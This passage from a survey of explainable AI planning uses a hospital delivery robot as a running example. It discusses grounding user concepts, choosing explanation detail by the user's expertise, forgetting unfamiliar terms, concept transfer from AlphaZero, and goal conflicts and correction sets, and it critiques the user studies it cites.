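Grounding is the link between a word and the situations it covers. In these systems the classifier is the grounding, so "lift held" means whatever the classifier accepts. Kambhampati and colleagues say the classifier should approximate the user's understanding of the word. For everyday words, labels from paid online workers are good enough, because people mostly agree on what counts as a door, but specialist words need examples from the people who use them.

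The Sokoban classifiers agreed with the researchers' scripts more than 99% of the time. The researchers decided which situations each script would accept, so this figure doesn't show whether the students would have accepted the same ones.

A small difference in meaning can seriously mislead the user. Suppose the labels for "lift held" came from the lift's log of key turns, but the nurse considers the lift held as soon as theatre calls for it. If theatre reserves the lift six times a day and turns the key four minutes after each call, the two meanings differ for 24 of the day's 1,440 minutes. The classifier's output therefore matches the nurse's usage more than 98% of the time, but she is most likely to complain during those 24 minutes. She sees the robot enter a lift that theatre has just reserved, asks why, and reads that the lift was not held. She will probably conclude that the robot is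 faulty, since nothing on the display suggests that it uses "lift held" differently from her.

*Alignment Games* (2026) calls such differences "conceptual misalignment". In its setting, generative AI, a user asks for a "clearer" paragraph, gets something she didn't want, and has to guess how the system interpreted the word. The paper proposes repairing the difference through structured exchanges of examples, contrasts and clarifications. For the lift, it might be enough to show the nurse one contrasting case, the minute before the key turns, and ask whether the lift is held then. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can attempt to align values. The hospital robot fits this argument because it obeys the rule about held lifts exactly but still breaks the rule as the nurse understands it.

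### When no candidate is left

If the nurse forgot to name "lift free", the precondition search rules out the porter, the ward door and the battery, leaving no candidates, which shows that her list is incomplete. The search for costs signals a gap when, even with all the concepts combined, the lower bounds don't add up to more than the cost of the robot's plan. If the program has instead learned a full symbolic model, a foil that the simulator rejects but the learned model accepts is a sign that something is missing.

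The program then has to get the missing concept from the user. Sreedharan and colleagues expect that simply asking for more concepts would bring in many irrelevant ones, so their book proposes a narrower question. The program shows the user two situations, one in which the action failed and one in which it works, and asks for a concept that is absent from the first and present in the second. It then shows her more situations in which the action works, and she checks that her concept is present in each. If it is absent from any of them, she has to pick another concept. Otherwise the program continues until its confidence that the concept is a precondition is high enough.

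The book recommends pictures of working examples that closely resemble the failure. If the failure happened at six in the morning and the working example shows the lift at noon with visitors about, the nurse could name many differences. The program can also highlight the parts of the picture that most affect the planner's decisions.

The book doesn't test this procedure on users, and two problems are easy to foresee. Someone comparing pictures won't think of a difference that no picture shows, such as a phone call from theatre. The nurse may well answer "there's no trolley at the doors", which would pass every check even though the trolley isn't the cause.

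#### Learning the new word with fewer questions

After the user names a concept, the program still needs examples of it. Random sampling is wasteful if the concept is rare. If the concept holds in 2% of situations, the user has to answer about 50 questions for each positive example.

Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, reduce the number of questions by asking how the new term relates to one the system already knows. In their example, an agent in a simplified Minecraft world has to deliver a ladder. It can make one from a plank, or fetch a broken one from a storage area and repair it. The user wants the agent to keep out of the storage area, but the system has no term for that area. She tells it that the agent must be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder. The system knows when the agent has the broken ladder, so it collects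 the situations just before the pickup, which are likely examples of being in the storage area. Situations a few steps away are also likely examples, and a situation picked at random is probably a counterexample. The user only has to confirm or correct these guesses.

On the ward, the nurse could say that theatre must hold the lift before its trolley enters, and the program could start from the moments before a trolley enters the lift.

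The system keeps the new term for later users. They don't have to teach it again, but they also inherit the first user's meaning.

### When a wrong explanation fits

If the list is empty, the system can at least tell that something is missing. The problem is harder to notice when the vocabulary lacks the right concept but contains a wrong one that fits. For example, if the nurse has named the trolley but not the hold, the search ends with the trolley as the only candidate, and the system reports it.

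A wrong concept can also survive by chance. Suppose a concept has nothing to do with the action, but is true in 99% of situations and happens to be absent at the failure. It has a 37% chance of being present in 100 successful trials in a row ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). The confidence estimate gives some protection, because it would rise from one half to only 0.73 for such a concept. But adding words to fill a gap makes this error more likely, because each new concept could also survive by chance.

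Kambhampati and colleagues consider the problem especially tricky when a system uses concepts to interpret what a person does. Say the nurse steers the robot by hand along the east corridor one night because a patient on the west side has just fallen asleep. The system has a concept for lit corridors but none for sleeping patients, and only the east corridor is lit. It concludes that she prefers lit corridors, which fits everything it has seen. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the system should always remain somewhat uncertain about such conclusions. This uncertainty leaves room for a correction, but the system still needs a way to get one. Telling the nurse the conclusion would take little effort, and she would reject it at once.

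### Choosing the concepts that matter for decisions

When the list of concepts is long, somebody has to decide which ones to use. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* selects concepts for agents that act on them directly, unlike the black-box planner, whose rules a program has to recover afterwards. It treats a concept as relevant if an agent without it would confuse situations that call for different actions.

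To make this precise, let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts well afterwards. For a chosen set of concepts $c$, the error is the largest difference in $Q$ between two situations that the concepts describe identically:

$$\epsilon(c) = \max_{s,s' \text{ alike under } c} \; \max_a \, |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

In the hospital, the trip by lift takes 16 minutes if the lift is held for theatre and the robot has to wait, and 4 if the lift is free. The corridor always takes 11. If the robot may use only one concept and that concept is "corridor lights on", it can't tell a held lift from a free one, and the error is 12 minutes. With "lift held" instead, the error is 0, because the lights don't affect how long either route takes.

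The guarantee is that the best policy using only these concepts loses at most

$$\frac{2\,\epsilon(c)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best policy of all. Here $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The bound is very loose. With the common value $\gamma = 0.99$, it multiplies the error by 20,000, so it is informative only when the error is almost zero.

In tests on four games and control tasks and a simulation of insulin dosing, the selection program chose a quarter of the available concepts each time. With perfect concept detectors, its agents scored 159% higher than the best simple alternative at balancing a pole, 44% higher at insulin dosing, 28% higher in a maze with a locked door and 5% higher at boxing. In Pong, they scored lower than the best simple alternative with perfect detectors but did best with imperfect ones. The proof that the program finds the smallest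 possible error doesn't cover the version tested, which dropped one constraint and gave extra weight to distinguishing situations with different best actions.

Another test used bird photographs, for which researchers usually work with 112 concepts hand-picked from 312. The program chose the same 112, but so did a much simpler method that picks the concepts whose values vary most. This result is therefore no evidence for the criterion itself.

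The criterion also does not account for whether anyone understands the concepts. The candidate concepts were mostly thresholds on measurements, such as whether a ball's sideways velocity is below −1. A ward would have to start with words its staff use and let the program shorten that list.

### Teaching the user a new term

Asking users about pairs of pictures works only if they have a word for the difference. A planner that learned from experience may rely on a pattern that nobody has noticed. When they wrote their book, Sreedharan and colleagues knew of no sufficiently general method for teaching people such concepts.

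Chess is a good test case because computers play it far better than people and anyone can check whether a player finds the right move. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human examples. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that AlphaZero's neural network had nevertheless developed many concepts that human players use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

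They represent a concept as a vector $v$, and its product with the network's internal activity $z$ shows how strongly the concept is present. To find one, they compare the continuation AlphaZero chose with a worse one that it considered and rejected. They look for a vector with few non-zero entries that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{\text{chosen}} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{\text{rejected}}$$

at every move $t$, or the reverse if the plan is to avoid something. This produces a great many vectors, most of them useless. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero didn't already know it and could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6%. They then removed another 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for them as well as AlphaZero's own. Fewer than 2 in 100 survived.

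Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

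| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough to make a queen sacrifice work several moves later. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

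Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error can't be right, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven. This is still evidence of improvement, but it is modest and comes from four people.

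It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A control group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have tested this. The researchers made that comparison only with the student program, which learned much less from random positions. The scores may also miss some learning. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, grandmasters in the last phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

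*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which the learner predicts whether the concept is present in new cases and the researchers compare the learner's answers with the machine's.

The grandmasters also never got a word for what they had learned. Schut and colleagues deliberately taught through examples so that they wouldn't need one, and they themselves found the concepts difficult to describe. A player may therefore learn a pattern but be unable to understand an explanation that refers to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin new words for such cases, precise enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. However, their demonstrations teach new words to a language model rather than to people, and those words control the length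 and variety of the model's answers.

Examples alone may also be a poor way to teach people who are not world champions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which people could not reliably learn a relational concept from examples, but could apply a definition that a program had learned. Somebody still has to put such a definition into words. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study that compared people learning a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits by themselves, from a language model's explanations, or from short explanations by experts. The researchers concluded that the language model's explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy.

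## Fitting the level of detail to what the user knows

Sreedharan et al. observe in their book that a physician explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a colleague. The two explanations differ in detail as well as wording. The hospital robot could use only words the nurse understands and still include so many facts about its battery, the door sensors and the slope of the ramp that the reason she needs is hard to find. But a simplified explanation may be false, or may leave out so much that it only repeats the decision.

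### What a foil reveals about the user's level

*Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) treats the user's mental model as a simplified version of the planner's task model. In its example, a Mars rover returns to base before observing a sandstorm, although the operator expected it to drive straight to a vantage point. It may be enough to tell the operator that the rover needs a new battery pack to watch the storm for half an hour. The rover's designer would learn more from the number of the pack on board, because she knows which packs run out too soon.

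*Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) creates the simplified versions by removing facts from the task model. A removed fact disappears from the starting situation, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. With ten removable facts, there are 1,024 versions. They form a lattice, a network in which each link adds or removes one fact, with the full model at the bottom and simpler versions above it.

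Removing facts from a model only loosens its constraints, so a plan that fails in the simplified model also fails in the full one. A system can therefore use the simplified model to show why a foil (the alternative plan a user suggests) fails, but not to show that a plan will succeed.

Suppose the hospital robot can ask theatre to release the lift, but theatre agrees only if the operation hasn't started. This morning, it has already started. A nurse asks why the robot didn't just take the lift. A porter asks why it didn't get theatre to release the lift first. The program considers two facts that either person may be overlooking.

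| Facts kept in the model | Nurse's foil: take the lift | Porter's foil: ask theatre, then take the lift |
|---|---|---|
| neither | works | works |
| lift free | fails | works |
| operation not started | works | fails |
| both | fails | fails |

People propose plans they believe will work. The nurse's foil works only in a model that leaves out the condition "lift free", so she needs to hear that the robot can't ride unless the lift is free. The porter's works only in a model that leaves out "operation not started", so he needs to hear that theatre won't release the lift during an operation.

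Each foil still fits two versions of the model. The program takes the simplest version in which the foil works and looks for the smallest addition that makes the foil fail. Further detail can't make a failed plan work again, so the same addition refutes the foil whichever version the user has. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that, for versions built by removing facts in this way, the smallest explanation for the simplest version is also the smallest for the user's own.

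The program can use a foil to work out what somebody is missing, but not what they know. Anyone who heard the porter's question would conclude that he knows the lift is held, since otherwise he would have no reason to involve theatre. The program can't draw that conclusion, because his foil also works in the model with neither fact, where asking theatre is a wasted step. This doesn't matter for one question, but a system that kept a record of each person's expertise would lose useful evidence.

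### How much the user has to read

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search on five standard planning tasks. For a single foil, one missing fact was always enough. This follows from the method, because one unmet precondition makes a plan fail. But the explanation covers every use of that fact, and some facts occur in many actions. In the rover task, an explanation changed an average of 3.6 entries in the user's model, compared with 169 for all the removable facts. In Sokoban, it changed 51 of 221. The researchers acknowledge that the user may already know many of these entries.

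If the user proposes several foils, the program needs a set of facts that together refute them all. Finding the smallest set is NP-complete, so an exhaustive search can become very slow. A faster method repeatedly adds the fact that refutes the most remaining foils relative to its length. With four foils in the rover task, this method took 49 seconds and changed 11.4 entries on average, while the exhaustive search took 204 seconds and changed 10.9.

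The shortest explanation may not be the easiest to understand. A robot that puts groceries away has to follow household rules, such as keeping medicines in the medicine cabinet, and its arm can reach and grasp things only in certain ways. Most people would understand an explanation based on the household rules more easily. Designers can arrange the lattice so that the program tries explanations based on these rules before it mentions the arm's movements. They have to judge which facts are easier to understand, because the lattice doesn't include that information.

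The lattice can also help when the user is mistaken, not just missing details. The program must then assume she may have misunderstood any fact in the task model. Once she correctly understands the facts in the explanation, the foil fails whatever she believes about the rest.

To find out whether less detail makes a task easier, Sreedharan and colleagues had 28 students play a version of Sokoban in which a switch must be on before the box will move. After an invalid move, half saw the complete state of the game and all the rules. The other half saw only the information related to an unmet precondition and to any others they had run into before. The second group finished in an average of 163.5 seconds, compared with 200.9 for the first. On a standard workload questionnaire, mental demand contributed 1.4 points to the second group's score and 2.9 to the first's, although the second group rated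 their own performance somewhat worse.

The paper gives no significance test for these differences, and with 14 people in each group they could be due to chance. The researchers also skipped the search through the lattice and picked one of the unmet preconditions at random. The study therefore compared shorter explanations with longer ones, and doesn't show whether adjusting the detail to each person's knowledge helps.

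### Simplifying without misleading

Removing facts is only one way to simplify a task. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, use four, which they illustrate with the robotic chef that can't bake a cake because it has no whisk:

- The program removes facts that don't affect the answer, such as whether the batter has bubbles in it.
- It ignores chance. Mixing fails a quarter of the time even with a whisk, but the simplified robot can always get the result it wants.
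- It replaces the goal with an intermediate one that every solution has to reach. If the robot can't make batter, it can't bake a cake.
- It leaves out irrelevant actions, such as using an industrial mixer that the house doesn't have.

All four make the task easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. If the robot can't make batter even in the easier version, it certainly can't bake a cake in the real one. The same reasoning works for costs. With $C^*$ again standing for the cost of the best plan,

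$$C^*_{\text{simplified}} \le C^*_{\text{full}},$$

so if a plan must cost at least 15 minutes in the simplified model, it must cost at least that much in the full one. In the hospital where the robot may wait for the lift, leaving out the minute for loading reduces the best trip by lift from 16 minutes to 15. The statement that this trip takes "at least 15 minutes" is still true. To show that the corridor is better, the program has to compare those 15 minutes with the corridor's real cost of 11, and not with its simplified cost of 10.

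Sreedharan and colleagues call a simplification sound if every such limit in the simplified model also holds in the full one. They introduce this condition to keep very simple explanations from becoming lies. A sound simplification can still mislead, since someone who reads only that mixing requires a whisk might buy one and expect a cake, although the mixing could still fail. They therefore also require the system to tell the user that the model is simplified and, where possible, how it differs from the original.

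### Forgetting unfamiliar terms

The lattice method works out what to explain from the user's foil, whereas *PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) starts from a list of terms the user knows. Vasileiou and Yeoh doubt that a system can know enough about a user's beliefs for ordinary model reconciliation. If it records only the beliefs it is sure of, its model of the user will be almost empty and its explanations needlessly long, but if it guesses, the explanations may not make sense to her. A list of terms requires the system to know less about the user, since even the new nurse knew the word "held", though not the rule.

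Vasileiou and Yeoh write the task model as a set of logical statements and explain a decision by selecting statements from which it follows. A single rule can be very long in this form. For example, the rule that only one action can happen at a time has to exclude every pair of actions, and 100 actions make 4,950 pairs. A user who asks why a truck can't drive to two places at once needs only one of these exclusions.

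To remove a term, the program uses a logical operation called forgetting. George Boole described an early version of it in the nineteenth century. The program keeps every statement that doesn't contain the term. It then combines each statement that contains the term with each one that contains the term's negation, a step called resolution, and keeps the results. For example, forgetting p turns "p or x" and "not p or y" into "x or y".

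The paper gives an example with four statements:

$$\{\,a,\;\; b,\;\; \neg a \lor c,\;\; \neg b \lor \neg c \lor d\,\}$$

The third statement, "not a or c", is another way to write "if a, then c". The fourth means "if b and c, then d". Since a and b are true, c follows, and then d. To forget a, the program keeps the second and fourth statements and combines the first with the third, which gives c:

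$$\{\,b,\;\; c,\;\; \neg b \lor \neg c \lor d\,\}$$

These statements still imply d. In the hospital, a could be "zone_7_state = 2", b "the ward needs dressings", c "the lift is held" and d "the robot takes the corridor". Forgetting a removes the engineer's code but keeps its consequence, which the nurse can understand. If the program had deleted every statement that contains a, it would also have lost the information that the lift is held, and d would no longer follow.

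Forgetting can't make an explanation false, because every new statement follows from the old ones. But it can remove the reason the explanation gave, as the rest of the example shows.

| Forgotten | Statements left | What the nurse reads |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d | The ward needs dressings and the lift is held. When both are true, the robot takes the corridor. |
| a, c | b, ¬b ∨ d | The ward needs dressings. When it does, the robot takes the corridor. |
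| a, b, c | d | The robot takes the corridor. |

In the last row, the answer to "why did it take the corridor?" is "because it did". A program that forgot every unfamiliar term would give this answer to anyone who knew only the terms in her question. The middle row may be worse in practice. Its rule follows from this morning's facts, but the nurse could easily think it means the robot always uses the corridor for dressings.

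#### Stopping before nothing is left

Vasileiou and Yeoh's solution is to forget only as much as necessary to make the explanation short enough. Let $\varepsilon^+$ be the statements to add to the user's beliefs, $\varepsilon^-$ the ones to withdraw, $\lambda$ the forgotten terms, and $F(\varepsilon^+, \lambda)$ what remains of the additions after forgetting. The explanation has to satisfy

$$|F(\varepsilon^+, \lambda)| + |\varepsilon^-| \le UB,$$

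where $UB$ is the largest number of statements this user should get. The program may not forget terms the user knows or terms in her question.

An existing program for model reconciliation supplies an explanation, and PLEASE tries forgetting different sets of unfamiliar terms until the result is within the limit. If none is short enough, it moves on to the next explanation. In another of the paper's examples, the user knows a and d, asks why c is true, and should get at most three statements. The full explanation has four:

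$$\{\,a,\;\; d,\;\; \neg d \lor b,\;\; \neg a \lor \neg b \lor c\,\}$$

The program can forget only b, which leaves three statements: a, d and "if a and d, then c". The user knows or has used every term in them.

However, the limit applies only to length. If the nurse's limit were four statements, the original explanation with "zone_7_state = 2" would pass unchanged. The one-line answer "the robot takes the corridor" would also pass if she knew none of the other terms, because the definition sets no minimum. Whether she gets that answer depends on the order in which the program tries the sets of terms, which the published algorithm doesn't specify. Forgetting a term can also make an explanation longer. If the term occurs in three statements and its negation in three others, forgetting it may replace those six with nine.

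#### Tests of PLEASE

Vasileiou and Yeoh ran the program on twelve problems from four standard planning tasks. By default, they removed 80% of the actions from the user's model and 80% of the preconditions and effects of the remaining actions, and limited explanations to 80% of the length of the shortest ordinary one. In the largest problem, forgetting 17 terms shortened an explanation from 85 statements to 68. With a limit of 60%, forgetting 34 terms shortened it to 51. Both lengths exactly equal the limits, so the program shortened the explanation only as far as required, and even 51 statements are far too many for a nurse on a busy ward.

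The size of the user's vocabulary had little effect on the length, because the program stops as soon as it reaches the limit. Forgetting also took much less time than finding the original explanation. The largest problem took about two and a half minutes in total.

In a user study, 120 people recruited online supervised an imaginary robot on a small grid. The robot moved where they sent it but also transmitted some data, and they asked it why. The explanation was in English, with Greek letters in place of some terms. Participants learned the meaning of one, two or three letters. Half of them then read an explanation that contained only letters they knew, and the other half read the original. All participants rated the explanation they read on seven statements, such as whether they could explain the robot's behaviour to somebody else.

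| Letters participants knew | Average rating, adapted explanation (out of 5) | Average rating, original explanation | Statements with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 2.48 | 7 of 7 |
| 2 | 4.16 | 2.65 | 7 of 7 |
| 3 | 3.48 | 2.79 | 3 of 7 |

People clearly preferred an explanation without meaningless symbols. The advantage shrank when they knew three letters, mostly because ratings of the adapted explanation fell. Ratings of the original explanation rose only slightly, although it should become easier to follow as people learn more of its terms. The adapted explanation may have become harder to read because it kept more terms, but Vasileiou and Yeoh do not settle whether this is the reason, and with 20 people in each group, some of the change could be chance.

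The study also relied entirely on participants' own ratings. It didn't test whether they could predict what the robot would do next or say when it would have behaved differently. Such a test would matter here because an explanation can be easy to read even when it leaves out part of the reason.

### When every reason is true but most don't help

An agent that learns by trial and error may have no logical statements from which to forget terms. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, studied how much detail people need when they learn from such an agent. Their definition of a concept is narrower than a fact the user has a word for, and has three requirements, which they illustrate with chess:

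- A concept has to come from people's knowledge of the task. "Capturing a queen" qualifies, but a higher expected reward does not.
- It has to relate to the goal. "King safety" qualifies, while "knight in A4" does not, because it doesn't show what the position is good for.
- It has to apply to many situations. "Checkmate" does, but a list of where every piece stands does not.

Under the second requirement, "avoids waiting for the lift" would be a concept, but "lift held" on its own would not. The definition suits actions with an immediate benefit. Das and colleagues exclude moves whose purpose appears only later, such as advancing a pawn to capture a rook two moves afterwards. This exclusion is a serious gap for explaining plans, where such moves are common.

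The researchers used hand-written rules to label moves with concepts and turned each combination of concepts into a fixed sentence. They then trained a neural network to match moves with sentences. For a new move, the program retrieves the sentence that fits best. In the board game Connect 4, it might recommend column 4 because this takes the centre and makes three in a row. The sentence describes what the move achieves, which may not be why the agent chose it.

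The other game was Lunar Lander, in which a player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The sentences gave the same three reasons in all but 809 of the 323,507 examples the researchers collected from a trained agent: the action brings the lander closer to the centre, reduces its speed and reduces its tilt. Every reason may be true and easy to understand, but a player who reads all three at nearly every step can't tell which one matters at that moment.

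Das and colleagues added two filters. The relevance filter removes reasons that aren't urgent. For example, it keeps position only when the lander has drifted more than 0.15 units from the centre. The researchers chose this threshold by looking at when a trained agent began to correct its course. The time filter combines repeated steps into one message. Instead of four separate messages, the player reads that the agent will alternate the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce the tilt.

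#### What players learned

In both studies, people played three scored games, watched an expert agent with one kind of explanation or none, and then played three more. The researchers measured how much the players' scores improved.

The Connect 4 study had 75 participants in five groups. People who read the retrieved explanations improved significantly more than those who got no information, those who saw only the agent's next move, and those who saw that move and how its estimated value compared with that of other moves. They improved about as much as people who read explanations whose concepts were all correct, although the program retrieved the wrong sentence about 14% of the time.

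In Lunar Lander, with 105 participants in seven groups, the unfiltered explanations did not help. People who got explanations with both filters improved significantly more than those who got unfiltered explanations, only the action, a comparison of values, or nothing. Das and colleagues report no significant benefit from either filter alone and conclude that both are crucial. But with about 15 people per group, the study may have been too small to detect a useful effect from a single filter.

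Some caution about the scores is warranted because they came from the reward functions used to train the agents, and in Connect 4 these gave points for the same concepts that the explanations mentioned. A player who learned to occupy the centre could therefore score higher without winning more games. The experiment also measured whether people became better players, not whether they understood why an agent acted as it did. Still, both groups in the most useful Lunar Lander comparison read about the same concepts and differed only in how many reasons they read and how often.

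Das and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and left automating them to later work. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* has since automated a related choice, but it selects one set of concepts for a whole task, and a lander would need the selection to change from one second to the next.

### Which details slow readers down

In their 2025 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the four simplifications on 180 people. Participants read a dialogue in which a traveller asks why she can't reach her destination within an hour. The answer described the available actions and went through one possible journey. Participants then chose from a list of ways to speed up the trip. One group got all four simplifications, four groups each got three, and one group got the full model.

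| What the explanation contained | Characters of text | Average time, in seconds | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 238 | 22 of 27 |
| Uncertain outcomes left in | 1,805 | 281 | 23 of 27 |
| Irrelevant actions left in | 2,274 | 370 | 24 of 27 |
| The final goal instead of an intermediate one | 2,429 | 249 | 17 of 24 |
| All facts left in | 3,211 | 300 | 20 of 24 |
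| The full model | 4,596 | 394 | 18 of 21 |

The table leaves out people who ran out of time or failed a check that they had read the instructions. The times cover only people who answered correctly. Compared with the fully simplified version, people took significantly longer with the full model, with irrelevant actions and with all facts left in.

Irrelevant actions slowed people down more than extra facts did, even though the text with irrelevant actions was almost a thousand characters shorter, so length alone doesn't explain the times. A reader probably has to consider each action as a possible step in the journey, but can skip a fact that doesn't seem to matter. People who had to follow the journey to its final goal were almost as fast as the quickest group but had the lowest share of correct answers, perhaps because they lost track of a longer chain of steps.

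The simplifications saved people more than two and a half minutes without clearly changing how often they were right. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the fall from 22 correct answers with the simplifications to 18 with the full model as a drastic reduction. But the analysis included fewer people from the full-model group, and a slightly higher share of them answered correctly (86% compared with 81%). Even if everyone left out is counted as wrong, the difference between 22 of 30 and 18 of 30 could easily be due to chance.

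The full model also had the highest share of satisfied readers, 90% (19 of 21) compared with 85% (23 of 27) for the fully simplified version. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the amount of text may have impressed people, but with groups this small, the difference may be due to chance.

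## From the reason to something the user can change

An explanation is actionable if the user can tell from it what to do or change to get a different result. Suppose the nurse wants dressings by one o'clock, but the robot can't bring them because builders have closed the corridor today and the lift is held for theatre. She is told that the lift is held for theatre, which gives her the right rule in her own words and at the right length. She understands and believes this reason, but still doesn't know whether to wait, ring somebody or walk down to the stores herself. "Ask the theatre desk to release the lift, or have the dressings delivered after two o'clock" would give her a next step.

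The two suggestions require different information. A program can find the later delivery by relaxing the nurse's deadline and planning again. To suggest the phone call, it needs information showing that an available lift would solve the problem and that the theatre desk can release the lift. Researchers have mostly studied changes to the request separately from changes to the situation.

### When the user has asked for too much

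A parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match are both evening activities, so no plan includes both. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use this example to introduce two kinds of set. A goal conflict is a minimal set of goals that no plan can achieve together. The only one here is {cooking, match}. A correction set is a minimal set of goals whose removal makes the remaining goals achievable. The example has two, {cooking} and {match}.

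"Smallest" means that the set contains no unnecessary goals. If $G$ is the set of all the user's goals, then $C \subseteq G$ is a conflict if no plan achieves all of $C$, but removing any one goal from $C$ leaves a set that some plan achieves. A set $R \subseteq G$ is a correction set if some plan achieves $G \setminus R$, but no plan achieves the goals that result from restoring any goal in $R$. The parent's three goals together are not a conflict, because the other two still conflict without shopping.

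The sets are harder to see when there are more goals. Suppose that on another morning the hospital robot has enough charge for 24 minutes of work. It has four jobs to do: meals (15 minutes), dressings (11), laundry (6) and blood samples (6).

| | Set | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | {meals, dressings} | needs 26 minutes |
| | {meals, laundry, samples} | needs 27 minutes |
| Corrections | {meals} | leaves 23 minutes of work |
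| | {dressings, laundry} | leaves 21 minutes of work |
| | {dressings, samples} | leaves 21 minutes of work |

Anyone who has the complete list of conflicts can work out the corrections without looking at the times. A correction must remove at least one goal from every conflict, since the remaining goals would otherwise still include an impossible combination. Dropping the meals resolves both conflicts. If the meals stay, the dressings must be dropped to resolve the first conflict, and either the laundry or the samples to resolve the second. Mathematicians call these corrections the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

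The conflicts can also be derived from the corrections. Every conflict contains at least one goal from every correction, because the robot can achieve all the goals that remain once a correction is dropped, so any set drawn only from those goals is achievable. The minimal sets that contain a goal from each of the three corrections are {meals, dressings} and {meals, laundry, samples}, which are the two conflicts.

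Both lists can grow exponentially with the number of goals. If the robot has time for any 10 of 20 equally long jobs, every group of 11 is a conflict and every group of 10 is a correction, so there are 167,960 conflicts and 184,756 corrections. One list can also be short while the other is long. If 20 jobs form 10 separate pairs that clash, there are only 10 conflicts but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ corrections, because each correction takes one job from each pair. Real tasks are usually less extreme. Eifler et al., in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, found it reasonably feasible to compute all the conflicts for adapted benchmark tasks, and considerably easier to compute only those relevant to a single question.

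### Six questions and the sets that answer them

Fouilhé and colleagues collected six types of question in interviews with the future users of an explainable planning system at a manufacturing company. Two types apply when no plan achieves all the goals the user has insisted on. The other four concern a goal that the current plan misses. In the table, the user first insists on all four jobs, then has a plan for the dressings, laundry and samples and asks about the meals.

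| Question | What the program looks up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the task unsolvable? | conflicts among the goals she insists on | Meals clash with dressings, and meals, laundry and samples don't all fit. |
| How can I make it solvable? | corrections for those goals | Give up the meals, or the dressings and one of the two short jobs. |
| Why are the meals not in the plan? | conflicts between the meals and goals the plan achieves | They clash with the dressings, and with the laundry and samples together. |
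| What if I insist on the meals? | the same conflicts | You lose the dressings, and you can't keep both the laundry and the samples. |
| Can I have the meals? | the same conflicts | No. (If there were none, yes.) |
| How can I get the meals? | corrections that don't include the meals | Give up the dressings, and also the laundry or the samples. |

For the third, fourth and fifth questions, the program computes

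$$\min_{\subseteq}\{\, C \setminus A \;:\; C \text{ is a conflict},\; C \subseteq T \cup A \,\},$$

where $A$ is the set of goals she asks about, $T$ is the set of goals the plan achieves, and $\min_{\subseteq}$ discards any set that contains a smaller one. For the last question, it takes the corrections that leave $A$ alone and removes from them any goals that the plan misses anyway.

The why-answer and the how-answer come from the same facts, but only the how-answer is safe to act on. A user who reads that the meals clash with the dressings may give up the dressings and try again, but this also fails because the meals, laundry and samples still need 27 minutes. The bare "no" to "can I have the meals?" is even less helpful. Fouilhé and colleagues chose that answer because human planners, when giving sample answers to this question, never considered giving up a goal that the plan already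 achieved.

Every correction proposes a change to the user's own request, but she may not have the authority to make it. The nurse can give up the dressings only if that decision is hers, and she probably can't cancel another ward's meals. The program also has no information about which goals matter most, so it lists what would have to be dropped, and the user has to decide what she can do without.

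### Do people find better plans?

Eifler and several colleagues tested whether people make better choices when they can ask about conflicts. Their studies all use the same web-based program. The user ticks the goals that the next plan must achieve, and a planner returns a plan. She can then ask why the plan misses some other goal before she makes a new selection.

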